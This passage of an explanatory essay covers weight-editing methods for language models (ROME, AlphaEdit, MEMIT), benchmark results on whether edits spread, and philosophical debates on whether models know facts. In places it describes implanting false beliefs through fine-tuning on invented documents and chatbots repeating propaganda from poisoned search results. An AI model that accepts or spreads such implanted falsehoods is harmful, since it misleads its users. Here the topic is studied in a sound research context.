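Real keys have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show how this works. Let k* be (1, 2) and let C be the identity matrix, which has no effect in the formula. The denominator is 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. For the key (2, −1), the numerator is 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0, so the key's output doesn't move. For the key (1, 0), the numerator is 1, so the output moves by a fifth of the full change.

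An edit at this layer therefore affects other facts only to the extent that their keys overlap with the edited key, and that overlap may have little to do with how the facts are related. If the key for "Reichstag building" were at right angles to the key for "Bundestag", an edit placing the Bundestag in Bonn would leave the value for the building unchanged. Answers to questions that mention the Bundestag by name are more likely to reflect the edit, because the new value enters the calculation and later layers can use it.

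To test ROME, Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to which models initially assign low probability. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 100.0% of edited sentences and 96.4% of rephrasings. For similar subjects whose old answer was still correct, the model gave that answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer changed the edited sentences just as reliably, but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

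Some edits also affected the model's open-ended writing. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. But ROME works in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change what it names as Seattle's iconic landmark. That requires a second edit.

### Protecting everything else

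Each edit slightly moves the outputs for other keys, and over thousands of edits the disturbances add up. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, address this by restricting edits to directions that the keys of other facts hardly use. They estimate those keys, K₀, from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia and construct a matrix P that removes from an alteration Δ any part that would affect them. Then

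(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the layer's outputs for the protected facts stay the same. In practice, ordinary keys make at least a little use of almost every direction, so the researchers treat directions below a small threshold as unused. They also add a term that protects earlier edits.

In the two-number example, suppose that (1, 0) is the key to protect. The edit can then use only the second number. The table compares this with ROME, first with C as the identity and then with 4 and 1 on its diagonal, as might happen if ordinary text made more use of the first number. (The AlphaEdit column leaves out a term that keeps alterations small.)

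| Key | ROME, C the identity | ROME, C with 4 and 1 on its diagonal | AlphaEdit, protecting (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), the edited key | 100% of the change | 100% | 100% |
| (1, 0) | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| (2, −1) | 0% | −35% | −50% |

A minus sign means the output moves the opposite way. Protecting (1, 0) makes the edit change the output for (2, −1), which the first version left unchanged. AlphaEdit depends on having enough directions that other facts hardly use.

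After AlphaEdit made 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases. The figure was 64.4% for ROME and 65.7% for MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can make many edits at once.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the result at 2,000 edits. But at 5,000 edits, the success rate fell to between 48% and 49% in all four models they tested, about what choosing randomly between the old and new answers would produce. By 10,000 edits it had recovered to 97.8% in one model and 69.4% in another, and the researchers don't know whether the recovery is real. AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, possibly because their layers are built differently. Even where the probabilities looked right, edited models often wrote incoherent text, and the researchers couldn't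 tell whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused it.

### Do the consequences follow?

Changing one fact can change others. For example, if parliament sat in Bonn, the river outside would be the Rhine. Rephrasing the edited sentence doesn't test whether a model's answers reflect these further changes, so in 2023 two groups of researchers built tests for this.

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) wrote questions that link two to four facts. If an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. They used only facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could recall individually.

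| GPT-J | Recalls the edited facts | Answers the linked questions | The same, writing out its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| After ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| After MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The unedited model already failed most of the linked questions, even though it could recall every fact they needed. The 7% score therefore partly reflects GPT-J's general weakness at combining facts. The drop from about 40% to 7% is a better measure of how little the edit carries over to these questions.

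In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) counted only edits the model had adopted and questions whose original answers it had known. One edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The model's answers should then also list Prince as Carminowe's sibling and give "Prince Roger Nelson" the same new brother. They should still name the same mother for Prince and include Tyka as his sister.

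Edited models averaged 38% to 66% accuracy across these tests. They almost always carried an edit over to another name for the same person, but were much worse at drawing logical conclusions from it. For GPT-J edited with ROME, accuracy on the logical questions was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and only 5.5% for popular ones, which have more related facts that need to change. Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 failures of a LLaMA model edited with ROME. The model had kept the original answer in only about a fifth of them. In the rest, it declined to answer or produced something wrong or irrelevant, so the edits often created new errors.

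### Does the new answer amount to a belief?

Both tests assume that the edit has changed the model's belief about the original fact. More recent evaluations give reasons to doubt this.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used edits to correct models' wrong answers to ordinary quiz questions, then asked the questions again. On Llama 2, six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier research. Two features of the earlier tests explain most of the gap. They supplied the correct words one at a time as the model answered, so an early mistake couldn't lead to others, and they cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. Without that cutoff, one edited model repeated Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name over and over when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. After 1,000 edits in a row, the average success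 rate was about 9%, and ROME's was 0.1%.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested whether edited models understand the new statement. One of their edits changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. A model that understands the edit should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but it shouldn't do so after "is not". The researchers also made the opposite edit, inserting the statement that her mother tongue is *not* English, and then asked the model what it is. They tested nine editing methods on Llama 3, using four datasets.

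| Dataset | Gives the new answer after "is" | Gives it after "is not" | Gives it after "is" when the edit said "is not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 96–98% | 67–77% | 76–86% |
| ZsRE | 94–96% | 83–89% | 82–92% |
| MQuAKE | 78–97% | 52–65% | 67–82% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65–78% | 4–8% | 34–56% |

The most damaging results are in the last column. An edit stating that Darrieux's language isn't English gives a model no reason to answer "English", but on most of the datasets the model usually gave the negated answer anyway. Editing seems to have linked the name to the word largely regardless of the sentence connecting them, which created a new surface regularity. Liu and colleagues compare this to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny, meaningless change to an input forces a chosen output.

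In their Wiki-CounterFact results, edited models rarely gave the new answer after "is not", so the word "not" sometimes did make a difference and the failure was not total, though they describe it that way. Unedited models can also mishandle "not", as BERT did when it completed "Paris is not the capital of" with "France".

In another test, which avoids negation, Liu and colleagues asked edited versions of Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, to judge whether the new statement was true or false. On Multi-CounterFact, the nine editing methods got the model to produce the new answer 65% to 94% of the time, but the model judged the same statement to be true only 27% to 37% of the time. A model that completes a sentence with "English" and then calls the sentence false doesn't have a stable disposition to treat it as true. If an edit hasn't changed the model's belief, it isn't surprising that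 the model doesn't draw the consequences of the new statement.

### An ideal reasoner for comparison

When a real fact is edited, it is often unclear which other answers should change. Hase and colleagues avoided this problem by creating an artificial world in which they could calculate the right response to every edit.

The researchers based the world on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and made some properties depend on others. For example, where someone studied affects their likely occupation, and their place of birth affects their likely citizenship. A program used these rules to write a corpus of 204 million tokens containing 100,000 true facts. Some sentences were deliberately wrong, but the right answer was always the most common. Others used "and", "or" and "not", or stated that a claim was true or false. They trained a model with 83 million weights from scratch on this corpus,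 and it learnt more than 90% of the facts.

Their standard of comparison was a Bayesian reasoner, a statistical model that updates its probabilities by the rules of probability theory. It starts with one imaginary observation of every possible answer and adds the real observations from the corpus:

P(answer) = (1 + times the answer appears) ÷ (number of possible answers + total appearances)

It then works out a person's occupation from where they studied:

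P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | university) × P(university)

An invented example has three universities and a corpus that places Grace at the first one seven times and never at the others. The probabilities that she attended each are 8/10, 1/10 and 1/10. If 60% of the second university's graduates are politicians, and 10% of the graduates of the other two, the probability that Grace is a politician is (0.8 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.6) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.15. An edit then moves Grace to the second university, and the reasoner treats the edit as 1,000 new observations. The probability that she attended the second university rises to 1,001/1,010, or about 0.99, and the probability that she is a politician rises to about 0.60.

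Hase and colleagues generated 5,000 test cases and made each edit by fine-tuning a rank-one change to the same kind of MLP matrix that ROME edits. The most informative cases are those where the reasoner changes its answer to a second question about the same subject.

| Question | Accuracy before the edit | Accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited sentence | 90% | 100% |
| The related fact that should also change | 97% | 1% |
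| The same property of a different subject | 91% | 90% |
| The related property of a different subject | 98% | 98% |

A model that kept its old answer would score close to zero on the related fact, because the correct answer has changed. When an edit placed the writer Grace Stone Coates at a university in San Salvador, the reasoner's most likely occupation for her changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model's didn't. Across these cases, the average gap between the model's and the reasoner's probabilities for the related fact grew from 0.34 to 0.59.

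The model also did not give a high probability to the statement that the edited sentence "is true". This is weaker evidence about editing, because the model's probabilities for statements using "and", "or" and "not" were badly inconsistent even before the edit. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better.

The 1% has another possible explanation. The reasoner infers a person's occupation only from their university, because the program that generated the corpus assigned occupations that way. It gives no special weight to sentences that state the person's occupation, but the language model had memorised such sentences. If you had often read that Coates was a Hollywood producer, learning that Coates had studied somewhere else wouldn't normally change your mind about the occupation. The model's answer is wrong in this artificial world, but keeping the original occupation could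 be reasonable if the facts were about a real person.

### Changing the belief without changing the fact

When a researcher edits a model to answer "Bonn" when asked where the Bundestag is, the Bundestag is still in Berlin and the training text still says so. The experiment shows how changing one answer affects the model's other answers. It can't show whether the model would have stopped answering "Berlin" if parliament had been in Bonn, because that depends on what the model would have learnt from different text.

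A model's beliefs can be sensitive to the truth even if they are poorly connected to each other. Suppose a model learnt each fact separately, reading in one place that the German parliament sits in Berlin and in another that the Spree flows past parliament. If a researcher edits the first answer, the second stays the same, so the model fails the ripple-effect tests. But if parliament sat in Bonn, people would have written different sentences about both the city and the river, and a model trained on them would get both right.

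The other model places every parliament in the country's largest city and derives its other answers about the parliament from that location. After an edit to "Bonn", it names the Rhine and directs visitors to the right railway station. It passes every ripple-effect test, but it would still answer "Berlin" after training on text from a world where the parliament is in Bonn.

Weight editing therefore tests integration, meaning how far a model's other answers depend on the edited one. Integration can still matter for sensitivity when a fact has consequences that nobody has written down. For example, few people write about how long the train journey to parliament takes from a particular Bavarian village. If parliament moved, a model's answer to that question could reflect the move only if it depended on the model's belief about where parliament is.

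An edit makes a small change to the weights that the model's own training would not have produced, after which the model runs as usual. It resembles what Lewis calls a small miracle, the small breach of natural law that starts off his counterfactual worlds. Editing is a good way to find out what else the model would output if it represented parliament as sitting in Bonn.

To test sensitivity, though, the small miracle would have to come earlier, for example in Schäuble's speech before the vote. It would then change the result of the vote, the newspaper reports and the training text. An edit to the weights comes after all of these, so it can change only the model's answers.

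AlphaEdit also keeps the edited model as close as possible to the original everywhere except at the edited fact, a kind of similarity to which Lewis gives little or no weight. That makes sense for correcting an isolated mistake. But if the protected facts include which building parliament meets in, the method helps to preserve an answer that should have changed. The result is like the world in which Nixon presses the nuclear button but the signal fails, so no war follows.

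Even a model that integrated an edit perfectly would need to know what kind of change the edit represents. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of missing context, because an edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no source or explanation. "The Bundestag sits in Bonn" could mean that Bonn won the vote in 1991, or that the members moved there last week because of a burst pipe. In the second case, the Reichstag would still be the parliament's usual building, so an unchanged answer might be correct.

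### Is the method at fault?

A defender of language models can reply, with good evidence, that poor results on these tests come from crude editing and that the model's knowledge may be well connected.

Cohen and colleagues also stated the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that", without changing any weights. LLaMA's average score on their tests was 29 points higher this way than with ROME, so the model could draw many of the right conclusions when it was given the fact as text. The comparison by Slocum and colleagues supports this, since their synthetic documents changed related answers that AlphaEdit did not change in the same model. After the same ROME edit, GPT-J answered more than twice as many linked questions when it wrote out its reasoning.

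The way ROME works may explain part of this, because it changes one layer, at the point where the model processes the subject's name. To answer "Where does the parliament of Goethe's native country sit?", the model first has to work out that the country is Germany. If it does so only after the edited layer, it may look up the parliament's location in later layers, which the edit didn't change. When the model writes "Germany" in its reasoning, it processes the name from the first layer again, so it can use the edited weights.

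Hase and colleagues add that ordinary training does not teach a model to revise its beliefs when someone adjusts its weights to favour one sentence. Even if a model's beliefs were coherent, a few such adjustments might not be the right way to change them. They suggest that edits may also spread poorly because the model cannot keep its beliefs consistent, or because it imitates many different authors and has no single set of beliefs to edit.

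Models can revise their beliefs inconsistently even when nobody has edited their weights. Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Epistemology of Language Models*, tested this using the philosopher W. V. Quine's idea that beliefs form a web, in which people protect general beliefs at the centre, such as scientific facts, and give up more particular ones at the edge. When asked for the best explanation of observations that conflicted with a general fact, the largest Flan-T5 model protected the fact 83% of the time. When asked which of two statements it should revise, it protected the fact only 7% of the time. GPT-4 preferred revising the claim that the kidney is in the abdomen to accepting that an observer had made a mistake. The odd wording of the second question may explain some of the difference, but an editing method can't, since no weights were edited.

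So the reply is right about many of the failures, but probably not all. A successful edit is easier to interpret. If a researcher changes only the city where the German parliament sits, from Berlin to Bonn, and the model then names the Rhine as the river outside, its answer about the river very likely depends on its answer about the city. If it still names the Spree, the researcher should first check whether it names the Rhine when told in the prompt that parliament sits in Bonn. If it does, the model can make the inference, and the edit may be at fault or the model may have learnt the river as a separate fact.

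## Would passing these tests show that a model knows?

Suppose a model did well in every experiment, answering "Berlin" after training on actual text and "Bonn" after training on text from the Bonn world, and naming the right river in each case. A sceptic could accept these results and still deny that the model knows where the Bundestag sits.

### Learning from other people

The sceptic might point out that the researchers changed only text, so the experiments show that the model's answers depend on what people write, but not that they depend on where parliament is.

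But most people who know where the Bundestag sits are in a similar position. Few have watched a debate there. They read about it or a teacher told them, and anyone who controlled everything they read could have made them believe it was in Bonn. Fred Dretske, who defended an early version of the sensitivity condition, still thought that we can learn things from people, but "only from people who wouldn't say it unless it were true" (quoted in *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief*, 2017). The speaker's connection to the fact therefore matters as well as the listener's connection to the speaker.

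The same paper applies this idea to two cases devised by Tristan Haze. In the first, a man has the delusion that his neighbour, a reliable tax lawyer, is a divine oracle. The neighbour tells him something true about tax law. Haze thinks the man doesn't know it. The paper disagrees, because the lawyer wouldn't have said it if it weren't true, but it accepts that the man's belief is badly supported. In the second case, the neighbour is a deceitful lawyer who spends years winning the man's trust, then tells him one true thing about tax law and five false ones. The man doesn't know the true one, because the lawyer would probably have said it even if it were false.

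A language model is rather like the man who believes in the oracle, because models that learn plausible claims even from documents labelled as fake can't have good grounds for trusting what they read. On this view they can still know things, provided that the text comes from writers who wouldn't have written it if it were false. A model that learnt a true claim only from a propaganda network that would have published it whether or not it was true would be like the man with the deceitful neighbour. Some philosophers hold that listeners also need their own reasons to trust a speaker. On their view, the experiments with labelled documents count heavily against the models.

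People can check more than a model can, though. Someone who doubts that parliament is in Berlin can take a train there. People also discover mistakes by accident, for example when they arrive in Bonn for a tour of parliament and find that it has moved. And they can test their sources against what they have seen themselves, so that if a newspaper gets a local flood wrong, they trust it less on everything else.

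A model that learns only from text can compare texts only with other texts. Developers can give it other connections to the world, such as a camera or people who reward truthful answers. *Are language models rational?* raises doubts about both, because people can reward only what they believe to be true and a camera supplies only how things appear. The paper adds that philosophers have long had similar doubts about human perception.

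The difference may not matter much for a fact like the location of the Bundestag, since most people never check it either. It matters more when the available text is wrong, because a person has some chance of discovering the error.

### Raised on lies

A German child whose family, teachers and newspapers all said that parliament sits in Bonn would grow up believing it. We still say that actual German schoolchildren know it sits in Berlin. So it seems unfair to deny that a model knows the right temperature for baking cakes merely because training it on 40,000 invented documents can make it believe a different one.

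*Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* has an example that helps to decide when such deceptions matter. A boy called Jimmy sees a zebra at London Zoo and believes that it is a zebra. He couldn't tell a zebra from a zonkey, a zebra-donkey cross that can look very like a zebra, but there are no zonkeys around. If the animal weren't a zebra, it would be a giraffe or a wildebeest, and Jimmy wouldn't take it for a zebra, so he knows that it is one. Jimmy then sees another zebra at a zoo in Crimea that also keeps a zonkey. He doesn't know that this animal is a zebra, because he might easily have been looking at the zonkey. His mother Sophia, a zoologist, can tell the two apart, so she knows in both zoos.

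The experiments with invented documents suggest that models are more like Jimmy than Sophia. Whether this keeps them from knowing something depends on how easily they could have been deceived about it. Hardly anyone has a reason to flood the web with false baking temperatures, but several groups have reasons to publish false war news. A model could therefore know how hot to bake a cake but not know who controls a town in Ukraine, even if it answers both questions correctly.

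A model that gives up the true temperature fails adherence, not sensitivity, and some defenders of sensitivity don't require adherence. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* treats adherence as a valuable feature of some kinds of knowledge, and Topey, in *Saving Sensitivity*, thinks there is compelling reason to deny that it matters.

If they are right, a model can know something even if training on false documents would lead it to believe otherwise. Jimmy sees a zebra and doesn't hear his tour guide joke that it is a painted donkey. He still knows it is a zebra, even though the joke might have changed his mind if he had heard it. Fine-tuning a model on false documents is like repeating the joke until Jimmy hears it.

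So a model that adopts an implanted falsehood may still have had knowledge beforehand. The result does show what would happen if text containing the falsehood became common.

### Is it still the same believer?

Nozick's condition concerns what S would believe if p were false. But training a model from scratch on altered text produces a different set of weights, so the test is a little like checking whether you know where parliament sits by asking a twin who grew up in a world where it sits in Bonn.

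This matters less if we take the training procedure as the method, as we did in the earlier calculations, because we are then asking what the procedure produces when the text is different, and any model it produces will do. But a conclusion about the procedure may not hold for every model it produces, just as a factory whose thermometers are accurate on average can still produce one that is stuck at 20 degrees.

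*Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* suggests another way round the problem, because it applies the counterfactual to a person's reasons. On its account, S knows p if

1. p is true.
2. S believes p on the basis of reasons R.
3. If p were false, R would not be the case.

For the model, R would be the reports that place the Bundestag in Berlin. If the Bundestag were somewhere else, those reports wouldn't exist, and we can judge that from history without deciding what a retrained model would be. We would still need to know whether this model believes "Berlin" on the basis of the reports. Experiments that remove or alter text provide evidence about that, just as a trial on other patients provides evidence about what a drug did for you.

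However, the account also requires that the reasons be experiences or facts that S knows. A model can't usually identify the documents it learnt from, so it's doubtful that it meets this requirement. A person who has forgotten which teacher told them about Berlin seems to have the same difficulty, but few people would say they no longer know what they were told.

The worry about a changed believer is more serious for fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights, so it is more plausibly the same believer than a model trained from scratch. But models trained on documents about one false claim also became much more likely to accept invented minerals as real, so their method of deciding what to accept had changed. A researcher could check for this by fine-tuning a second copy on the same number of documents that agree with what the model already believes. If that copy also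 starts to believe in invented minerals, some of the effect comes from fine-tuning itself, not from the false claim.

### Golfers, eggs and loaves

All of this assumes that sensitivity is a good standard for knowledge. In Jonathan Vogel's best-known counterexample, sixty golfers in a tournament are about to play a short but difficult hole, and a spectator believes that not all of them will get a hole-in-one. Surely the spectator knows this. But the spectator would still believe it even if all sixty were about to get one, so the belief is insensitive.

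The spectator's belief rests on induction, meaning that it goes beyond the cases observed so far. Ernie's belief that his rubbish has reached the basement and a model's belief that the Bundestag still sits in Berlin also rest on induction. If Vogel is right, insensitivity alone doesn't stop any of these beliefs from being knowledge.

Kelly Becker, who defends sensitivity, accepts that the spectator doesn't know that some players will miss, and says the spectator knows only that this is extremely probable. Other defenders argue that some of these beliefs are sensitive after all, because we should sometimes let the past vary when we imagine the fact being different. Topey also thinks it isn't obvious that induction produces counterexamples to sensitivity.

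Even so, similar inductive beliefs can differ in sensitivity. Suppose you taste nine loaves from a batch, find them salty, and conclude that the tenth is salty too. If it weren't, the baker would probably have left the salt out of the dough, and the other nine would have tasted different, so your belief is sensitive. Suppose you also crack nine eggs from a box, find them fresh, and conclude that the tenth is fresh. If the tenth were bad, it would probably be the only bad one, so your belief is insensitive. Your evidence seems about equally good in both cases, so it would be odd if you knew about the loaf but not the egg.

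Sensitivity does better with lotteries. If you have one ticket among 10,000, the probability that you will lose is 99.99%, but most people hesitate to say that you know you will lose. Sensitivity explains the hesitation, because you would believe the same thing if you held the winning ticket. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* adds that someone who buys a cheap car because they expect to lose is responding to the odds, not to the fact that they will lose. Language models can also be right very often by guessing whatever is most probable. A model that guesses Enrico Fermi's birthplace from his name is responding to the odds, even though the same method may give the right answer for most Italian names.

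### The red barn

Saul Kripke's objection uses the example of a region full of fake barns, where genuine barns are always red and fakes are always green. You see a genuine red barn in a field where someone would otherwise have put up a green fake. Your belief that there is a barn in the field is insensitive, since the fake would have fooled you. But your belief that there is a *red* barn is sensitive, because you wouldn't have believed that if you had seen a green fake. So if sensitivity separates knowledge from lucky belief, you know that there is a red barn but not that there is a barn, even though you can infer the second from the first.

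This violates closure, the principle that we know whatever we correctly infer from things we know. Dretske and Nozick were willing to give up closure, which has made many philosophers reluctant to accept their theories.

The same thing could happen to a model. Suppose a government bans an app by decree number 412. A network of fake news sites would have reported a ban even if there had been none, but they would not have given a decree number. A model trained on those sites would still have believed that the app was banned, so that belief is insensitive. Its belief that decree 412 banned the app is sensitive, because without a ban no text would have mentioned the decree. A researcher who tested only the detailed claim would get an overly favorable result, so it's worth testing the plain claim too.

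Defenders who want to keep closure disagree about whether the two barn beliefs are knowledge. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* holds that a known fact can serve as a reason. Jimmy knows that he is looking at a zebra in London, so he can infer, and thereby know, that it isn't a zonkey, although he couldn't tell the two apart by looking. By the same rule, you could know that there is a red barn and, by inference, that there is a barn. Topey thinks that both barn beliefs are right by luck, and that sensitivity is too lenient about the red one.

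Topey also extends sensitivity to beliefs that seem to inherit their good standing. A jury that has seen overwhelming evidence of guilt may also believe that nobody planted all of it as part of an elaborate plot. That second belief is insensitive, because a good enough plot would have produced the same evidence. On Topey's proposal, a belief in p is true by more than luck if either

- S would not believe p if p were false, or
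- S believes some q whose truth is enough for p to be true, that belief is itself true by more than luck, and S takes the grounds for q to be enough for p as well.

The jury's belief that the defendant is guilty meets the first condition, and their belief that nobody framed the defendant then meets the second. A model's belief that the Bundestag isn't secretly meeting in Bonn while every journalist reports from Berlin could meet the second condition in the same way, if the model takes its grounds for "Berlin" to rule out such a conspiracy. Experiments with altered text couldn't show that this belief is sensitive, because the conspiracy would leave the text unchanged.

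### Truths that could not have been false

On the standard theory of counterfactuals, any statement that begins "if 7 + 5 were not 12" is automatically true, because mathematical truths hold in every possible world. So if Bobby believes that 7 + 5 = 12 because his grandmother guessed the answer and told him, his belief passes the sensitivity condition, but he doesn't know the answer.

*Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* replaces the standard theory with one from relevance logic, in which the "if" part of a statement must be relevant to the rest, so "If 7 + 5 were not 12, the sun would rise" is no longer automatically true. Bobby's belief can fail the condition because his grandmother's guess had nothing to do with the sum. Topey proposes using situations that we can't definitively rule out by thought alone, even if they are impossible. For someone who hasn't settled whether a theorem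 is true, its being false is such a situation.

Either change makes it meaningful to ask whether a mathematical belief is sensitive, but neither provides a corpus on which to test it.

Many epistemologists now prefer a rival condition, safety, which requires that S could not easily have formed a false belief by the same method. Topey stays with sensitivity, arguing that a belief can be safe merely because the fact could not easily have been different, even if the belief does not respond to that fact.

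Topey also recommends separating the question of what knowledge is from the question of when a belief is true by more than luck. Philosophers often conflate the two. If sensitivity belongs to the second question, as Topey thinks, good results on altered text would be evidence that a model isn't right by luck. Whether the model knows would also depend on what else knowledge requires, starting with belief.

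### Tracks in the snow

*Are language models rational?* points out that we can learn about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow doesn't know anything about wildlife. Similarly, a dictionary contains information that it doesn't know. Both examples are a problem for the view that dependence on the facts is enough for knowledge. If no deer had crossed the field, there would be no deer tracks, and the tracks depend on the deer at least as reliably as most human beliefs depend on the facts.

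The paper argues that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, even if it represents the world in some detail. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas a representation inside such a model is defective if it leads to bad predictions of the text. An inaccurate representation of the world would therefore not be defective if it were simpler and predicted the text better. Training the model on true text doesn't change this, because its function would still be to predict that text.

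Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers might give the model's internal states a new function, that of being true, and they could then count as beliefs. Giving the model a camera could have the same effect, as could training it on text that developers chose because it was true. The paper is cautious about all three and leaves open exactly what it takes for a state to have truth as its standard.

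This is a reason for researchers to be careful about which model they test. Many of the small models in the experiments were trained only to predict text. If this argument is right, they had no beliefs for altered text to change, although the experiments still show what their answers depended on. Under the looser definition of belief as a stable disposition, those models can have beliefs too.

The paper also proposes a way to measure how strongly a model believes something, for models that have beliefs. The researcher asks whether p is the case and adds up the probabilities of every way of saying yes, written as(p), and every way of saying no, written ds(p). The strength of the belief is

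cr(p) = as(p) ÷ [as(p) + ds(p)]

Suppose that, when asked whether the Bundestag sits in Berlin, a model gives a total probability of 0.72 to replies such as "yes" and "indeed", 0.08 to replies such as "no", and 0.20 to replies that avoid the question. Then cr(p) is 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9. A researcher could compare this number before and after altering the training text, but it would still come from a single question. A single question can mislead, as it did with the edited models that completed a sentence with "English" and then called that sentence false.

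### Weaker kinds of knowledge

Some philosophers avoid the dispute about belief by looking for a less demanding kind of knowledge. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can have tacit knowledge, a notion Martin Davies developed in 1990. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule describes an internal structure that causes the system's behaviour, even though nobody could read the rule off directly.

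Two networks could both answer "Paris" to every question about where the Eiffel Tower is. The first stores a separate answer for each question, while the second answers them all through one shared mechanism. They behave identically, but only the second has tacit knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. A researcher can tell them apart by interfering with their mechanisms. In the second network, one change should alter every answer about the tower and leave answers about the Brandenburg Gate alone.

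That is roughly what Meng and colleagues found when they edited facts in GPT models, and Budding takes their results as preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge. Budding also cautions that the same parts of a network may serve many unrelated facts, and that later researchers found edits work about as well in places where the tracing method had not located the fact. The more recent tests with "not" raise another doubt. An edit would also carry over to new wordings if a shared mechanism linked a person's name to "English" whatever the sentence says, but that mechanism wouldn't represent what language the person speaks.

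Tacit knowledge of this kind also doesn't have to be true. After an edit that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model still has a shared mechanism for answering questions about the tower, but its answers are wrong. Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge amounts to knowledge in any stronger sense.

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, propose that models have "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities. They contrast it with the "worldly" knowledge that people have, and discuss how far instrumental knowledge might come to include worldly knowledge. They suggest that a model that produces appropriate outputs may have learned the structure of a task, and that this structure may reflect real things and their causes.

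In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson reply that this treats language models as agents when they are only models. A weather model can represent a storm accurately, but nobody thinks it knows rain is coming. If they are right, no result with altered text could show that a language model knows something, however closely its answers followed the facts. The experiments would show that it is a good model of what people have written, or perhaps of the world they wrote about.

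Abilities alone can't distinguish a model trained on honest text from one trained on consistent lies. Both could describe the way from the station to parliament, answer follow-up questions and plan a visit, but only the first model's directions would get a visitor there. So even if instrumental knowledge is real, we need something like sensitivity to say what the first model has that the second lacks.

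### What philosophers and computer scientists mean by "know"

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) reviews how researchers in language processing use the word "know" and finds inconsistencies and gaps. It adapts five definitions from philosophy to language models and reports a survey of 105 people, mainly professional philosophers and computer scientists, about which definitions they preferred. The survey asked separately whether language models know things now and whether they could in theory. The distinction is useful because someone might think that today's models fail only for reasons that better training could fix.

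The definitions require different evidence, and experiments with altered text are more relevant to some than to others.

| What knowledge is | What altered text could add |
|---|---|
| True belief | Little about whether the belief is true, but some evidence of whether the model has a stable belief at all |
| Justified true belief | Evidence of whether the reasons a model gives are the ones its answer depends on |
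| A basic state that cannot be broken down into belief and other parts | Hard to say, since no list of conditions settles who has it |
| True belief that comes from an intellectual virtue | Evidence of whether the model was right because of an ability or by luck |
| Whatever allows accurate predictions | A test of whether the accuracy lasts when the facts and the text change |

Fierro and colleagues consider reasoning steps and cited sources as possible forms of justification. A model that answers "Berlin" from its weights alone gives neither, though many current chatbots show reasoning steps and cite sources.

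### Looking it up

A chatbot that searches the web before answering can find out about changes that happened after its training, though it still depends on what people write.

How much this helps depends on several steps. Suppose a burst pipe forces the Bundestag to move to Bonn, and take some invented figures. The chatbot searches in 80% of conversations. When it searches, it finds a current report 95% of the time, and it follows the report 90% of the time. It then stops answering "Berlin" with probability 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.68. In the other 32% of conversations it relies on its weights and says "Berlin" 98% of the time. So

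P(answers "Berlin" | parliament has moved) = 0.316 × 0.98 = 0.31

The model avoids the false answer with probability 0.69, compared with 0.02 from its weights alone. Searching every time would raise the probability to 0.86, still below the threshold of 0.95, because the model sometimes fails to find the report or ignores it. A model may be least likely to search when a fact seems settled, which is when a change would be unexpected.

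Search can also mislead the chatbot. If it follows 90% of the reports it finds, it may follow a false report of a move as readily as a true one. The models that Slocum and colleagues tested mostly accepted what a simulated search returned, whether it was true or false. Following whatever the search returns therefore improves sensitivity when the results are accurate but reduces adherence when they aren't.

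The audits of 2025 and 2026 fit this pattern. Chatbots rarely supported Kremlin-aligned claims that the press had widely debunked, but they often repeated such claims in data voids. Like Jimmy in his two zoos, the chatbots may be using much the same method in both cases, with honest reports available only in the first.

Search is easier for researchers to test because they can change a search result in seconds, while changing a corpus means training a new model. The weights also stay the same, so nobody can object that the experiment replaced the original model with a different one. If a chatbot cites an official page for its answer, the researcher can change the page's text and ask again. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the page, and the citation is poor evidence that the answer was justified.

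### Working it out

Many current models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. For ordinary facts, this can't give them new evidence about the world, because the reasoning starts from what is already in their weights or prompt. It can help them use what they have, as it did when Lehmann and colleagues asked models to compare rivers, but it rarely led a model to reject a falsehood that Slocum and colleagues had implanted.

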